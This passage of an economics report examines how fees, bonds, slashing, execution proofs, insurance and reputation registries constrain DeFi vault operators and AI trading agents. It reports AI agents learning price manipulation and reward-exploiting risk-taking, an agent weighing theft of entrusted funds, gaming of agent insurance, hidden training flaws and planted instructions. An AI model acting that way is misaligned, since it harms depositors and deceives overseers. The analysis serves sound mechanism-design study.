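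The high-water mark does nothing to stop the mimic, because the vault's value rises every year until it collapses. Other common remedies reduce the profit without removing it. For a vault that starts with 100, the unskilled manager expects to gain the following over ten years, ignoring interest:

| Arrangement | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Fee paid every year | 16.8 |
| Yearly fees held back, and forfeited if the vault collapses within ten years | 11.2 |
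| One fee on the total gain after ten years | 12.3 |
| Fee paid every year, manager owns 10% of the vault | 15.1 |
| Fee paid every year, separate bond of 20% of the vault, topped up as it grows | 0 |

A clawback takes back past fees after a loss. At best, it produces the result in the second row, reducing the manager's total pay to zero but not below, so a gamble still has no downside for the manager. A deferred fee has the same weakness because, although the manager is less likely to collect it, the amount grows with the vault's apparent success.

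Owning part of the vault also fails to deter this bet, because a fair bet costs a risk-neutral owner nothing on average. Ownership does help deter bets that lose money on average, but the stake may have to be large. If the chance of winning were only 88%, the vault would lose 3.2% on average, and the fees would still exceed the manager's share of that loss unless the manager owned more than about 35% of the vault. A risk-averse manager would want to own less of a vault that might collapse, though Foster and Young note that the manager can spread the risk over several funds with independent bets. The manager could also offset the stake with trades elsewhere.

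After a series of vault failures in late 2025, people in DeFi discussed requiring managers to put up capital that takes the first losses. The manager would hold this junior tranche, and the other depositors would hold the senior one. Suppose the manager contributes 10 of a vault's 100 in capital and charges a 20% performance fee on the rest. There are two fair bets, each of which gains 10 if it succeeds.

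| Manager's expected gain | Bet that loses 20 one time in three | Bet that loses everything one time in eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stake of 10 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Junior stake of 10 | −1.47 | 1.64 |

The junior stake makes the first bet unprofitable, because the manager's 10 is gone before depositors lose more than 10 in total. It does not affect the second bet, because a total collapse wipes out every stake whatever its rank. A manager who still wants to gamble would therefore switch to bets with rarer, larger losses, which take longest to show up in a track record.

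A separate bond works differently, because the manager loses it in a collapse but does not earn the vault's return on it. The no-skill bet stops paying when

penalty × chance of collapse ≥ fee × chance of success.

For a vault worth 100, the expected penalty is at least the expected fee when D × (0.1/1.1) ≥ 2 × (1/1.1), so the penalty D must be at least 20. This minimum is the same whether the bet aims for a gain of 5% or 50%, because the odds of collapse rise in proportion to the gain. A risk-neutral manager with a 20% fee needs a bond worth 20% of the vault, and one with a 10% fee needs 10%. For a $50 million vault, that is $10 million or $5 million. The bond works only if someone can prove the fault and collect the money.

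Foster and Young show that a bond this large also drives away skilled managers. Someone who can earn an extra 10% on any money gives up 2 a year by locking up 20, which equals the fee on a vault of 100. With any larger bond, both kinds of manager stay out. This argument assumes that the skilled manager could have earned the same return on the locked money. In DeFi, a strategy may absorb only a limited amount of money before its returns fall. A manager already at that limit gives up much less by posting a bond, so a bond could deter only unskilled managers.

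Another way to stop managers from gaming their fees is to let depositors see their positions. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* finds that deferral and clawbacks will not prevent gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* shows that a manager's contract also needs trading restrictions, because without them the manager can trade in ways that undo the fee's incentives. A vault contract can enforce such restrictions directly, for example by leaving options markets off the list of permitted calls. Lending against fragile collateral has the same pattern of steady income and rare large losses as selling options, but it is harder to rule out because it is many vaults' main business.

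### Stream Finance and the vaults that lent against it

DeFi vaults could in principle be more transparent than hedge funds, because anyone can read a blockchain. But Zbandut and Goldstein distinguish vaults that can lend only in on-chain markets from vaults that can send deposits to ordinary accounts, from which the money can go into leveraged trades or assets outside the blockchain.

Stream Finance ran a vault of the second kind. On 4 November 2025, it disclosed a loss of about $93 million and stopped deposits and withdrawals. Protos' *Stream Finance halts withdrawals after $93M loss, xUSD depegs 75%* reports that Stream blamed an external fund manager. Stream's vault token, xUSD, fell to $0.30 from a target of about $1.27. The day before the disclosure, an attack had taken $128 million from the exchange Balancer, and The Defiant reports that the resulting alarm set off a run on Stream.

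The damage spread because other vaults had lent against xUSD, often in loops. In a loop, a borrower posts the token as collateral, borrows dollars, buys more of the token and posts that as well. If lenders advance 80% of the collateral's value each time, a borrower who starts with $100 can hold up to $500 of the token and owe $400. If the token yields 8% and the loans cost 5%, the borrower earns 20% a year on the original $100. But a 20% fall in the token's price eliminates the borrower's money, and lenders bear any further loss. After a 75% fall, the collateral is worth $125 against loans of $400.

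The Defiant also reported an estimate by the DeFi group Yields and More that borrowers owed lenders about $285 million on loans linked to Stream. Coinspeaker lists the most exposed lenders as TelosC ($123.64 million), Elixir ($68 million) and the curator MEV Capital ($25.42 million). Many of the markets did not liquidate the loans because their price feeds tracked the token's intended value instead of its trading price. In one of MEV Capital's markets, borrowers had taken all the available money and the interest rate had reached 88%. Until a vault writes such loans down, this interest can raise its reported share price, and its manager can earn fees on the interest even if borrowers never pay it.

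MEV Capital eventually lost business because of its exposure. Protos' *Four months on, MEV Capital falls victim to $4B DeFi daisy chain* reports that the assets it managed fell from $1.5 billion to $300 million and that another firm was to take it over. Total assets in yield vaults fell by almost half from $10 billion within a month, through both withdrawals and losses. These events fit the theory of hidden tail risk, but they do not establish that fees caused managers to take that risk. Stream gave no details of the external manager's trades, so the loss could have come from fraud, an error or a reasonable bet that failed.

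A second failure, in March 2026, shows how software can send deposits toward a high yield that exists only because a market is broken. An attacker with a stolen key created about 80 million unbacked USR, a token meant to be worth $1, and sold them until the price fell to $0.23. Some lending markets still valued USR at $1, so traders bought it cheaply and borrowed against it at the false price. This borrowing drained the markets of cash and pushed up interest rates. Protos' *Resolv hack shows DeFi learned nothing from last contagion* reports that curators' automated strategies then sent in more deposits, in some cases for hours. The transfers stayed within caps the curators had approved. The software responded to the high rates without checking their cause, so this could happen without any curator intending it.

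### When an AI is chosen for its yield

An operator who selects agents by recent yield can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose the operator tests 100 versions of an agent. Ninety lend safely at 5%, and ten make the fair bet that gains 10% or loses everything. After a year, about nine of those ten have survived, and they rank above all the safe lenders. The operator deploys the top-ranked agent, which has a one-in-eleven chance of losing everything in the next year. Testing on past data may not reveal the risk, since a five-year test would contain no collapse 62% of the time.

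Training a model on fee income has a similar effect, even without any instruction to gamble, because the model's reward then has the same shape as the manager's option. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), a trading agent learned only from its profits and had to start and end each round with no holdings. It found trades that made money on average by moving the market price, without knowing how the simulated market worked. High volatility made this harder to learn. *Trade-R1* (2026) raises the concern that training language models on realised profit alone can teach them to exploit volatility instead of reasoning well. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) warns that agents trained for average performance can look competitive and still suffer rare but catastrophic losses.

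Prompts can increase risk-taking without any training. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, let six older or smaller models choose repeatedly among a safe exit and three gambles that all lost money on average. The riskiest and the least risky gamble had the same expected loss. When the prompt asked a model to set its own profit goal, the results changed as follows:

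| | No goal | Self-set goal |
|---|---|---|
| Games ending in bankruptcy | about 19% | about 36% |
| Choices of the riskiest gamble | 26–32% | 38–42% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 48–50% |

The no-goal figures include results from prompts that told the model to maximise its reward, and that instruction did not raise the bankruptcy rate in this game. A yield target in an agent's instructions might therefore be riskier than a general instruction to earn as much as possible, but the experiment tested only targets that the models set themselves.

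Being able to change the stake after a loss mattered even more. In a slot-machine game, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose one stake and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake each round. A vault's agent also makes new decisions all the time. But the models tested are weak by current standards, and the game involved no fees or depositors.

Other experiments show more cautious behaviour. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) placed language models in a trading game in which people usually produce a bubble and a crash. The models mostly traded near the asset's fundamental value. This is evidence against a general tendency to speculate, but the game did not test how models trade when they receive a share of the gains and someone else bears the losses.

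The largest record from live use is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a company that runs trading agents. It covers 3,505 vaults that traded joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days, each with users' real money and an agent based on the same Qwen model. The median vault lost about half its value and 16.2% made a profit, but users as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. The contest was also harsh, since it charged 2.3% on every trade and periodically eliminated the weakest token.

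A second group of agents, mostly trading simulated money at live prices, borrowed to make larger bets. Their median leverage was five times the money at stake in both calm and volatile markets. The share of positions that ended in forced liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth of cases to 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. Liquidations made up 3.2% of all positions but 74% of gross losses, so a short record without any would have made the strategy look much better than it was.

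Barton and colleagues also found that the agents' ranking in one period barely predicted their ranking in the next (a correlation of 0.018). Identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart through luck alone, so an operator who kept the top performers would mostly have been selecting for luck.

These agents did not earn fees, so their losses are evidence of poor risk control, not of a response to incentives. Much of the risk came from the users' settings. Each step up on a five-point risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and 62% of liquidations came from one combination of strategy and trading frequency that accounted for 11% of positions. Agents that stated how far the price could move before liquidation still chose the same position sizes as the others, and they were liquidated more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%.

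An operator can train a model on a reward that counts losses. Foster and Young object to large penalties because skilled managers will refuse the contract, but a model in training cannot refuse. In the earlier example, scoring a collapse at −20 on a vault of 100 would remove the model's gain from the no-skill bet. The training data would have to include enough collapses for the penalty to matter, and the operator would have to want the model to avoid the bet, even though the operator's own fee still rewards it. A depositor cannot easily check what reward the operator used.

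Automatic exits are easier to check. Barton and colleagues calculated that closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39%, but the strategy would still not have made money. About 60% of the improvement came from avoided liquidations. They also assumed that every trade went through at the quoted price, which a vault holding xUSD in November 2025 could not have relied on.

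## Bonds, slashing and the evidence needed to enforce them

A bond worth a fifth of the vault would have removed the profit from the unskilled manager's bet, but only if someone could prove the fault and collect the money. Proof is rarely certain, so some cheats escape and some honest operators lose money by mistake. Both kinds of error affect how large a bond must be.

### How large the bond must be

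Let B be the bond and F the operator's fee for a year. Let G be what the operator could gain by cheating, p the chance that a cheat loses the bond, and q the chance that an honest operator loses it anyway. The locked money could have earned a return elsewhere, so let r be its yearly cost. The operator expects to gain

- F − rB − qB if it is honest;
- F + G − rB − pB if it cheats.

Honesty pays at least as well when (p − q) × B ≥ G, which means

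B ≥ G ÷ (p − q).

The participation constraint requires the fee to cover the costs of an honest operator:

F ≥ (q + r) × B.

Suppose the operator could gain $100,000 by cheating, with q at 2% and r at 5%.

| Chance that a cheat loses the bond | Smallest bond | Smallest yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $113,600 | $8,000 |
| 60% | $172,400 | $12,100 |
| 30% | $357,100 | $25,000 |
| 10% | $1,250,000 | $87,500 |
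| 2% | No bond is enough | |

Weak evidence raises the bond and also the fee that depositors pay. Reducing mistakes would lower the fee. With p at 30%, cutting q from 2% to 0.5% would reduce the minimum fee from $25,000 to about $18,600.

Contract limits also make bonds cheaper by reducing G. Even with p at 90%, an operator that could steal all of a $50 million vault would need a bond of $56.8 million and a yearly fee of almost $4 million. The hourly limit and three-hour pause described earlier cap the theft at $3 million, which lowers the bond to $3.4 million and the fee to about $239,000, or 0.5% of deposits.

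Only evidence that appears before the operator can withdraw the bond counts towards p. A bad loan may take a year to fail, so a bond that the operator can withdraw at a week's notice would hardly deter bad lending. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, describe the same trade-off in how long to lock the money that secures blockchains. If the lock is too short, the penalty may come too late, but if it is very long, the operator comes to treat the money as an entry fee, because a refund in the distant future is worth little today.

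### What a contract can check by itself

A blockchain can verify transactions, signatures and the state of its contracts but not, as the forum post *The Airgap Problem in DeFi* points out, whether one person controls two accounts, whether an event happened in the outside world, or whether a participant acted in good faith. The post proposes six changes to a blockchain's basic rules and claims they would make lying unprofitable, but it only sketches the argument.

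The clearest evidence comes from validators, who on many blockchains lock up money, called stake, for the right to add blocks. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same position, the two signatures are sufficient proof of the offence. Anyone can submit them, and the software can check them and take part of the stake, regardless of why the validator signed twice.

Alston and colleagues surveyed the penalties on the largest networks of this kind and sorted the triggers into two groups, harmful behaviour and non-participation. Harmful behaviour includes signing two blocks, vouching for bad data and leaving out transactions. Non-participation means being offline. Its penalties grow with the length of the outage and, on some networks, with the number of validators offline at the same time.

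These rules generally apply regardless of motive. Alston and colleagues argue that trying to punish only malice would lead to many mistakes, since attackers hide what they are doing. As a result, honest operators can lose money through accidents, which is the kind of case q represents. In September 2025, for example, Ethereum penalised 39 validators at once. According to cryptonewz (2025), the cause was a problem with the operators' own infrastructure, and the protocol that linked them had not been compromised.

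A vault contract can reject a forbidden trade, so bonds are more useful for conduct that the contract cannot block in advance. For example, an operator might sign contradictory promises to two customers or fail to respond to an alert within ten minutes. The contract can check both using signatures and timestamps.

A bad investment decision is much harder to judge. Alston and colleagues expect AI agents to need penalties because they will make risky decisions for other people, but warn that it is often hard to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or used its discretion properly. If a 9% loan fails, the blockchain records the loss but not whether the loan was reckless when the agent made it.

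### Proving which model ran

A vault's operator might promise depositors that a particular, well-tested model chooses the trades, then secretly use a cheaper one. Two technologies let a contract check which model the operator used.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without disclosing everything that went into it. The operator publishes a hash of the model. For each decision, it produces a proof that the model with that hash returned a given output for a given input. The contract can check the proof without running the model or having access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

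A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that one system needed almost 15 minutes to prove a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Another took 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a model with 8 billion, so a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. These were earlier research systems, and the field has improved fast. The time to prove one decision by a standard image classifier fell from 88 seconds in an early system to 2.2 seconds in a later one. But the strongest models of 2026 are far larger than any of the models in these tests.

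An agent that has three hours to leave a failing market can't wait eight hours for a proof. It could instead trade immediately and submit the proof later, and the contract could take the agent's bond if no valid proof arrived by a deadline.

Secure hardware is much faster. The model runs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter, and the processor signs a statement of which program it loaded. In one design that Xia and colleagues describe, the enclave made an image classifier only 9% slower, whereas earlier designs had made it 26 times slower. Most commercial projects choose hardware because of this speed. But everyone then has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken Intel's SGX enclaves with side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. An operator that could forge the signed statement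 could run any model without risking its bond.

Even a perfect proof shows only that a given model produced an output from an input. If an agent buys at a manipulated price, as in the earlier example, the proof of that decision is still valid. An operator could also run the model 20 times with different random seeds and submit only the answer it preferred, unless the contract fixed the seed in advance.

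| What went wrong | Would a proof of execution expose it? |
|---|---|
| The operator ran a different model | Yes |
| The operator supplied false data | Only if the contract also checks the data |
| The model's aims differed from its user's | No |
| The model misread a decimal point | No |
| An outsider planted instructions in the model's input | No |
| An outsider stole the signing key | Yes, unless the thief can run the model too |

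These proofs therefore help mainly against a cheating operator. Xia and colleagues add that no existing work connects a proof of how a model was trained to a proof of what it later did, so a model with a hidden flaw from training would pass every check.

### Challengers, juries and appointed evaluators

A cheaper method is to accept each result unless someone disputes it. The operator posts the model's output and a bond, and anyone may rerun the model during a challenge period. If the results differ, the operator and the challenger typically split the computation in half, find the half that contains their first disagreement, and repeat. About 30 rounds narrow a run of a billion steps to a single disputed step, which the contract can then carry out itself.

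Xia and colleagues cite a system of this kind that handled a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary PCs. No result is final until the challenge period ends, and the system needs at least one honest challenger. Both sides must also get exactly the same answer from the same input, which requires fixed random seeds and identical arithmetic.

Honest challengers need a reason to keep checking. Suppose each check costs $20 and a successful challenger receives half of a $113,600 bond. Checking then pays only if the chance of finding a cheat exceeds about one in 2,800. If the operator is reliably honest, challengers lose money and stop. The actual probability of detection then falls towards zero, and cheating becomes profitable again. A designer can avoid this by paying challengers to check, or by planting deliberate errors for them to find.

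Large rewards for challengers also let an operator that expects to be caught recover part of its bond by challenging itself from a second account. If half the bond goes to the challenger, the operator loses only the other half, so the bond must be about twice as large to have the same deterrent effect.

Rerunning the model cannot settle whether a loan was reckless, so a contract needs people or other models to judge such questions. Suppose someone accuses the operator once a year whether or not it has cheated, and a single evaluator judges correctly 80% of the time. Then p is 80% and q is 20%. With the same G and r as before, the operator needs a bond of $166,700 and a fee of $41,700. If a jury of five such evaluators votes independently and the majority decides, it is right 94% of the time. The bond then falls to $113,100 and the fee to $12,200, excluding the jurors' pay.

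Most of that saving disappears if the jurors make the same mistakes, as they might if they all run on one model. Bribery is also a risk, because an operator about to lose $113,100 could pay three of the five jurors $37,000 each and still lose less. Jurors can post bonds too, but someone must then judge the jurors. ERC-8033, a proposed Ethereum standard, has a council of agents put up stakes and commit to their answers before revealing them. Committing first prevents jurors from copying one another's votes, but they can still agree on them privately.

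Relying on one appointed verifier is simpler but can fail badly. KelpDAO's $292 million loss, described earlier, came through its only verifier, which belonged to the messaging company LayerZero. The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero, claims it endorsed setup used in $292 million rsETH* (2026) reports that the company behind KelpDAO sued LayerZero in September, alleging that the attacker tricked a LayerZero developer into installing malware and that LayerZero had approved the use of one verifier. LayerZero says the setup contradicted its advice to use several verifiers, and its co-founder calls the claim "meritless".

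Signatures on the blockchain can't settle who was at fault in this case. The court may have to decide what each company told the other in 2024 and whether LayerZero protected its systems properly. If the allegations are true, the verifier was hijacked and its operator gained nothing, so there was no cheating for a bond to deter.

### Deterring cheats and paying victims

To deter cheating, a bond must exceed what the operator could gain, but to compensate depositors, it must match what they could lose, which may be far more. If a malfunction destroys $1 million, for example, the operator gains nothing, and a bond of $113,600 would repay 11% of the loss.

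The bond makes malfunctions rarer only if the operator responds by taking more care. Suppose $5,000 of testing a year would cut the chance of a serious error from 4% to 1%, and that an error costs the operator its bond 90% of the time. The operator tests if

bond × chance of losing it after an error × reduction in the error rate ≥ cost of testing.

With the $113,600 bond, the left side is 113,600 × 0.9 × 0.03, or about $3,070, so the operator skips the tests. It would run them only if the bond were about $185,200 or more. Yet if an error would cost depositors $1 million, the tests are worth $30,000 a year to them. A bond large enough to prevent theft can therefore be too small to give the operator a reason to test.

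The same calculation applies to a model whose aims differ from its user's, as long as tests can detect the difference. If they can't, the operator can reduce the risk only by narrowing the agent's permissions or no longer using it. The bond gives the operator a reason to guard against hijacking by protecting its keys and filtering the agent's inputs, but the attacker has nothing at stake. An attacker might extort the operator by threatening to make its agent commit a punishable fault.

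Some evidence suggests that penalties increase care. Alston and colleagues report that companies that run validators for many customers have built systems to prevent accidental double-signing, and that some advertise that they have never been penalised. However, advertisements do not measure error rates, and a validator's faults are much simpler than a trading agent's.

Where slashed funds go matters greatly to depositors, though it does not affect an honest operator's incentives. Some contracts burn (destroy) the funds, which deters misconduct just as well as paying them out but gives the victims nothing.

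### Insurance that an operator can't easily game

Insurance can cover losses larger than any bond, but an insured operator has less reason to avoid them. The operator may also hide from the insurer which model it uses. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) works out terms that would stop an operator from exploiting the insurance in these ways. The insurer compares each risky action with a safe default and charges a toll for the extra risk. A gate blocks actions that would exceed the budget.

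Chen lists five ways to cheat this system:

- splitting one action into smaller, cheaper ones;
- choosing the safe default after seeing the toll;
- spreading actions over several accounts or sessions;
- using a model that often returns invalid output;
- declaring a reliable model and running a worse one.

An earlier paper by Chen deals with the first two by fixing the default in advance and charging for the running total. The running total can also cover several accounts. Suppose an agent issues $1,000 of refunds and each account's first $100 is exempt from the toll. An operator who splits the refunds evenly across ten accounts pays nothing. If the insurer instead adds the accounts together and charges 50% of the total, the toll is $500 however the operator divides the refunds. This assumes the insurer can tell that one operator controls all ten accounts, and a blockchain cannot establish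 that.

Invalid output is a subtler problem. An agent whose instructions the software can't read does no damage, so an insurer might count the failure as safe and charge nothing. Let f be the share of outputs that are invalid, V the value of a successful action, t the average toll, C the operator's cost from a failure and k a fee for each failure. The operator expects to gain, per step,

(1 − f) × (V − t) − f × (C + k).

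Without the fee, a less reliable model is more profitable whenever t > V + C. A fee of at least t − V − C removes that advantage.

Chen tested this with data from simulated customer-service tasks. The model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid output in all six runs of a pilot, but in only 36% of a larger set of 25 runs. The average toll was about $7,131. With V set at $1,350 and C at $500, both assumed values, the operator would lose $5,782 per step with a reliable model and only $500 with one that always failed. A failure fee of about $5,282 would make the two losses equal. This removes the financial advantage of bad output, but the operator still loses money either way and has no reason to join the contract.

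To stop an operator from declaring the wrong model, the penalty must satisfy

penalty ≥ gain from the false report ÷ chance of detection.

If the false report saves $200 in tolls and the insurer detects it 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $667 to deter it. If detection is impossible, no finite penalty works. If the premium is also $50 lower for the better model, the gain from the false report rises to $250 and the minimum penalty to $833.

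This is the bond inequality with q set to zero, because Chen assumes that the insurer never penalises an honest report. That assumption is hard to meet when the evidence is statistical. Suppose the declared model fails 5% of the time, the cheaper one fails 15% of the time, and the insurer imposes a penalty after three or more failures in 25 runs. The insurer would catch the cheaper model about 75% of the time but would also punish an honest operator about 13% of the time. The smallest sufficient penalty would then be $323, and honest operators would lose $41 on average, which the contract would have to repay in some other way.

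Chen also shows that the insurer can break even while honest operators still want to join. Let S be an honest operator's gain from the contract before any premium, and let D be the amount by which expected tolls exceed the insurer's expected costs. If S is $500 and D is $200, the contract can range from the insurer charging a $500 premium, which leaves the operator with no gain, to the insurer paying the operator $200 up front and breaking even. The result requires both S and D to be zero or more. In the customer-service example, S was negative unless staying out would have cost the operator even more.

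The proof covers only the five listed tricks, and only operators that keep one model for the entire term. An operator that could choose the data used to set the tolls would have a sixth trick. Chen also stresses that a contract operators can't game may still insure an unsafe agent, because it doesn't stop outsiders from manipulating the model.

### One stake behind several services

Locked capital is expensive, so operators would like to use one stake for several purposes. In the first example, reducing r from 5% to 1% would cut the smallest fee from about $8,000 to $3,400. Restaking is meant to reduce the cost of capital by letting money that already secures Ethereum also serve as a bond for other services. EigenLayer, run by Eigen Labs, is the best-known restaking system.

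Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, compare two ways of doing it. An operator can partition a stake, so that each service has a claim on its own part, or reuse it, so that every service has a claim on the whole. Let E be the total amount pledged, counting reused money each time. Let H be the sum of the squared shares of the total that go to each service, which is 1/3 for three equal shares. Let c be the correlation between slashings and v the variance of the claim on a single pledged dollar. Then

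variance of total claims = v × E² × [c + (1 − c) × H].

Adding services lowers H but does not remove c, the part of the risk that comes from shared causes. Partitioning leaves E unchanged, so spreading the stake across more services reduces the risk, but only down to a minimum. Reuse increases E with every added service. The table applies the formula to a $1 million stake, assuming a correlation of 0.2 and a 2% yearly chance that each service takes everything pledged to it. The standard deviation measures how widely claims vary around their average.

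| Services | Average claims, partitioned | Standard deviation, partitioned | Average claims, reused | Standard deviation, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $140,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $95,600 | $60,000 | $286,900 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $74,100 | $200,000 | $740,800 |

If three services each claim the whole $1 million stake in the same week, their claims total $3 million. Sharing a stake this way weakens deterrence as well as compensation. An operator that could cheat all three at once, for $100,000 each, would gain $300,000 but could lose the stake only once. With p at 90% and q at 2%, the shared bond must be at least about $340,900, the same as three separate bonds combined. Reusing a stake can save money without weakening deterrence only if the operator can't cheat all the services at once.

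Zhang and colleagues also simulated four pools of capital that compete for rewards from 12 services. With a strong common cause linking the failures, the pools' rewards grew 2.47 times when the limit on reuse rose from one to 12, while average claims in the worst 1% of cases grew 3.77 times. The pools pledged about four times their capital and left the rest of the allowance unused. Ignoring the correlations when choosing a portfolio raised its true variance by 6.3%.

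The simulation used invented data and treated faults as random events, so it shows how the risks grow but does not estimate EigenLayer's losses. It also leaves out deliberate attacks and changes in how careful operators are. Zhang and colleagues list shared software and cloud providers among the causes that can affect many operators at once. If many operators ran agents on the same AI model, a flaw in that model could have a similar effect.

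Since EigenLayer introduced slashing in April 2025, an operator can allocate part of its stake to one service, and only that service can slash it, according to EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet*. This prevents two services from slashing the same stake, but an operator could still lose several allocations at once through one software fault.

EigenCloud's *Intro to Slashing on EigenLayer* explains that each service sets its own slashing conditions outside the protocol, and may choose to have none. Operators choose whether to accept these conditions. EigenCloud's *slashing concept* gives inaccurate or improper work as an example of a broken commitment, and states that a service may take everything an operator has allocated to it once safety delays have passed. The money is then burned or redistributed. An operator's q therefore depends on how well each service writes its rules and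 whether it applies them honestly.

At launch, EigenCloud named two partners that were testing slashing. LayerZero planned to use it to back the verifiers of its messages, and a network for access to blockchain data planned to use it to enforce promises about uptime and response times. These were plans on a test network, so they are not evidence of what either company slashes for in late 2026. The examples in the launch announcement all concern tasks with a measurable result, such as a correct proof or a prompt reply, and none involves judging an investment.

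The participation constraint has proved a serious problem for restaking. Webeconomia's *Ether.fi abbandona EigenLayer* reports that in early September 2026 the sector held about $10 billion and earned roughly $100,000 a week in fees. That is about 0.05% a year, compared with 2.7% for ordinary staking. Even if restaking had no other cost, this return would compensate for only about a one in 1,900 chance per year of losing the whole stake.

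Ether.fi, which manages more than $5 billion, decided to leave EigenLayer. Its chief executive said that restaking offered no significant returns and that customers saw it as a risk. Webeconomia also cites the end of promotional rewards and the KelpDAO theft, so slashing was not the only cause. *Restaking después de la fiebre* (Maldonado, 2026) likewise describes a sector that secures billions but earns hardly any fees. The total in restaking had fallen to $6.81 billion by 25 November, according to CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026).

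## Reputation when an agent can start again under a new name

A bond ties up money, and nobody can collect it without proving a fault. Reputation avoids both problems. Customers can stop hiring an agent even when the evidence against it is too weak to justify slashing its bond, and its operator then loses future income. But reputation is attached to a name, and an operator that can cheaply replace the name after a theft may lose very little.

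### Three registries and an escrow contract

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for public records of agents on Ethereum. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe the version that went live on Ethereum in January 2026, and days later on two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base. It has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the owner can sell. The token points to a file describing the agent's services, and the owner can change the file.
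- The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Each is a number with up to two free-form labels, such as "uptime". Any account can rate an agent except those registered as its owner or operator.
- The Validation Registry is meant to hold verdicts from independent checkers, such as someone who reran the model. Xiong and colleagues found no live version on these networks by 13 May 2026.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* was stricter, with scores from 0 to 100 and a rule that an agent had to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it. Even so, the draft warned that one party controlling many accounts, known as Sybil identities, could inflate a fake agent's reputation.

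An entry in the registry shows which account owns an agent, but not who controls that account. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) calls the first a protocol identity and the second an economic identity, and notes that ERC-8004 provides only the protocol identity. A customer whose money is stolen may therefore have a permanent public record of the theft but no way to identify whom to sue.

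*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a companion standard for paying agents. A client who wants a $1,000 risk report, for example, pays the money into a contract and names an evaluator. The provider submits a hash of the finished report, and the evaluator either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, the client can reclaim the money. There is no appeal, and the evaluator may be the client, who could then read the report, reject it and pay nothing.

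This escrow protects the fee, but an agent may hold far more of the client's money than that. Crapis and colleagues describe an extension for token swaps in which the client also sends the provider the money to exchange. The provider can't submit the job without depositing the new tokens, but nothing forces it to submit. If a client sends $50,000 for a swap with a $100 fee and the provider disappears, the contract refunds only the $100. A participant in the forum thread *ERC-8183* pointed out that a single job of this kind is a poor fit for a yield strategy, because the agent's work continues after it opens a position.

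### When a good name is worth stealing with

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that decides, period after period, whether to work honestly or to steal what customers have entrusted to it. Their model uses these quantities (with some symbols simplified here):

- F is the reputation level, from 0 to 1, and M is its maturity, meaning how much history supports it.
- v(F, M) is the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent each period. It rises with both F and M.
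- θ is the share of that volume the agent can steal, and f is the fee it earns on the volume if it is honest.
- s is the stake, as a share of volume, which the agent loses if it steals. Locking up each dollar of stake costs a per period.
- k is the cost of restarting after a theft.
- q is the quality of the agent's work, which costs c(q).
- β is the value today of a dollar received one period later.

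In the current period, the agent gains

- (θ − s) × v − k if it steals;
- f × v − a × s × v − c(q) if it is honest.

The agent must also consider the future, because good work raises F over time. If it steals, it has to start again under a new name, with the small volume that a new name gets.

The example below uses values from the paper's simulations: θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, k = 0.05, a = 0.03, β = 0.9 and v = √(F × M). A new name starts with F and M both at 0.01, and a volume of 1 stands for $1 million. Gatta and colleagues get an exact solution by assuming that reputation changes slowly enough to treat as fixed. An honest agent then spends nothing on quality, and a steady income is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 times one period's income.

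| | Modest record (F = 0.36, M = 0.25) | Strong record (F = 0.81, M = 0.64) | Perfect record (F = M = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume per period | $300,000 | $720,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of honesty, no stake | $180,000 | $432,000 | $600,000 |
| Value of theft, no stake | $165,400 | $459,400 | $655,400 |
| Value of honesty, 10% stake | $171,000 | $410,400 | $570,000 |
| Value of theft, 10% stake | $135,100 | $387,100 | $555,100 |

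Without a stake, the agent with the strong record can steal $504,000. It pays $50,000 to restart, then earns $600 a period under its new name, which is worth $5,400 today. Its net gain of $459,400 exceeds the $432,000 it could expect from staying honest, even though it never recovers its old business.

The agent with the modest record does better to stay honest. Each extra dollar of volume adds 60 cents to the value of honesty and 70 cents to the value of theft, so theft becomes the better choice above about $446,000. In general, this simplified case makes theft more tempting as reputation grows if

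θ − s > (f − a × s) ÷ (1 − β).

The left side is what the agent gains from stealing one dollar of volume, and the right side is what it would earn over time by serving that dollar honestly. If β were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the right side would double to $1.20, and a better reputation would then make theft less attractive.

Contract limits can have the same effect by lowering θ. If the agent could steal only 50% of the volume, honesty would pay more than theft at every level in the table. A hijacker loses nothing when the agent's name is ruined, so a strong reputation does not deter hijacking and makes the agent a more valuable target.

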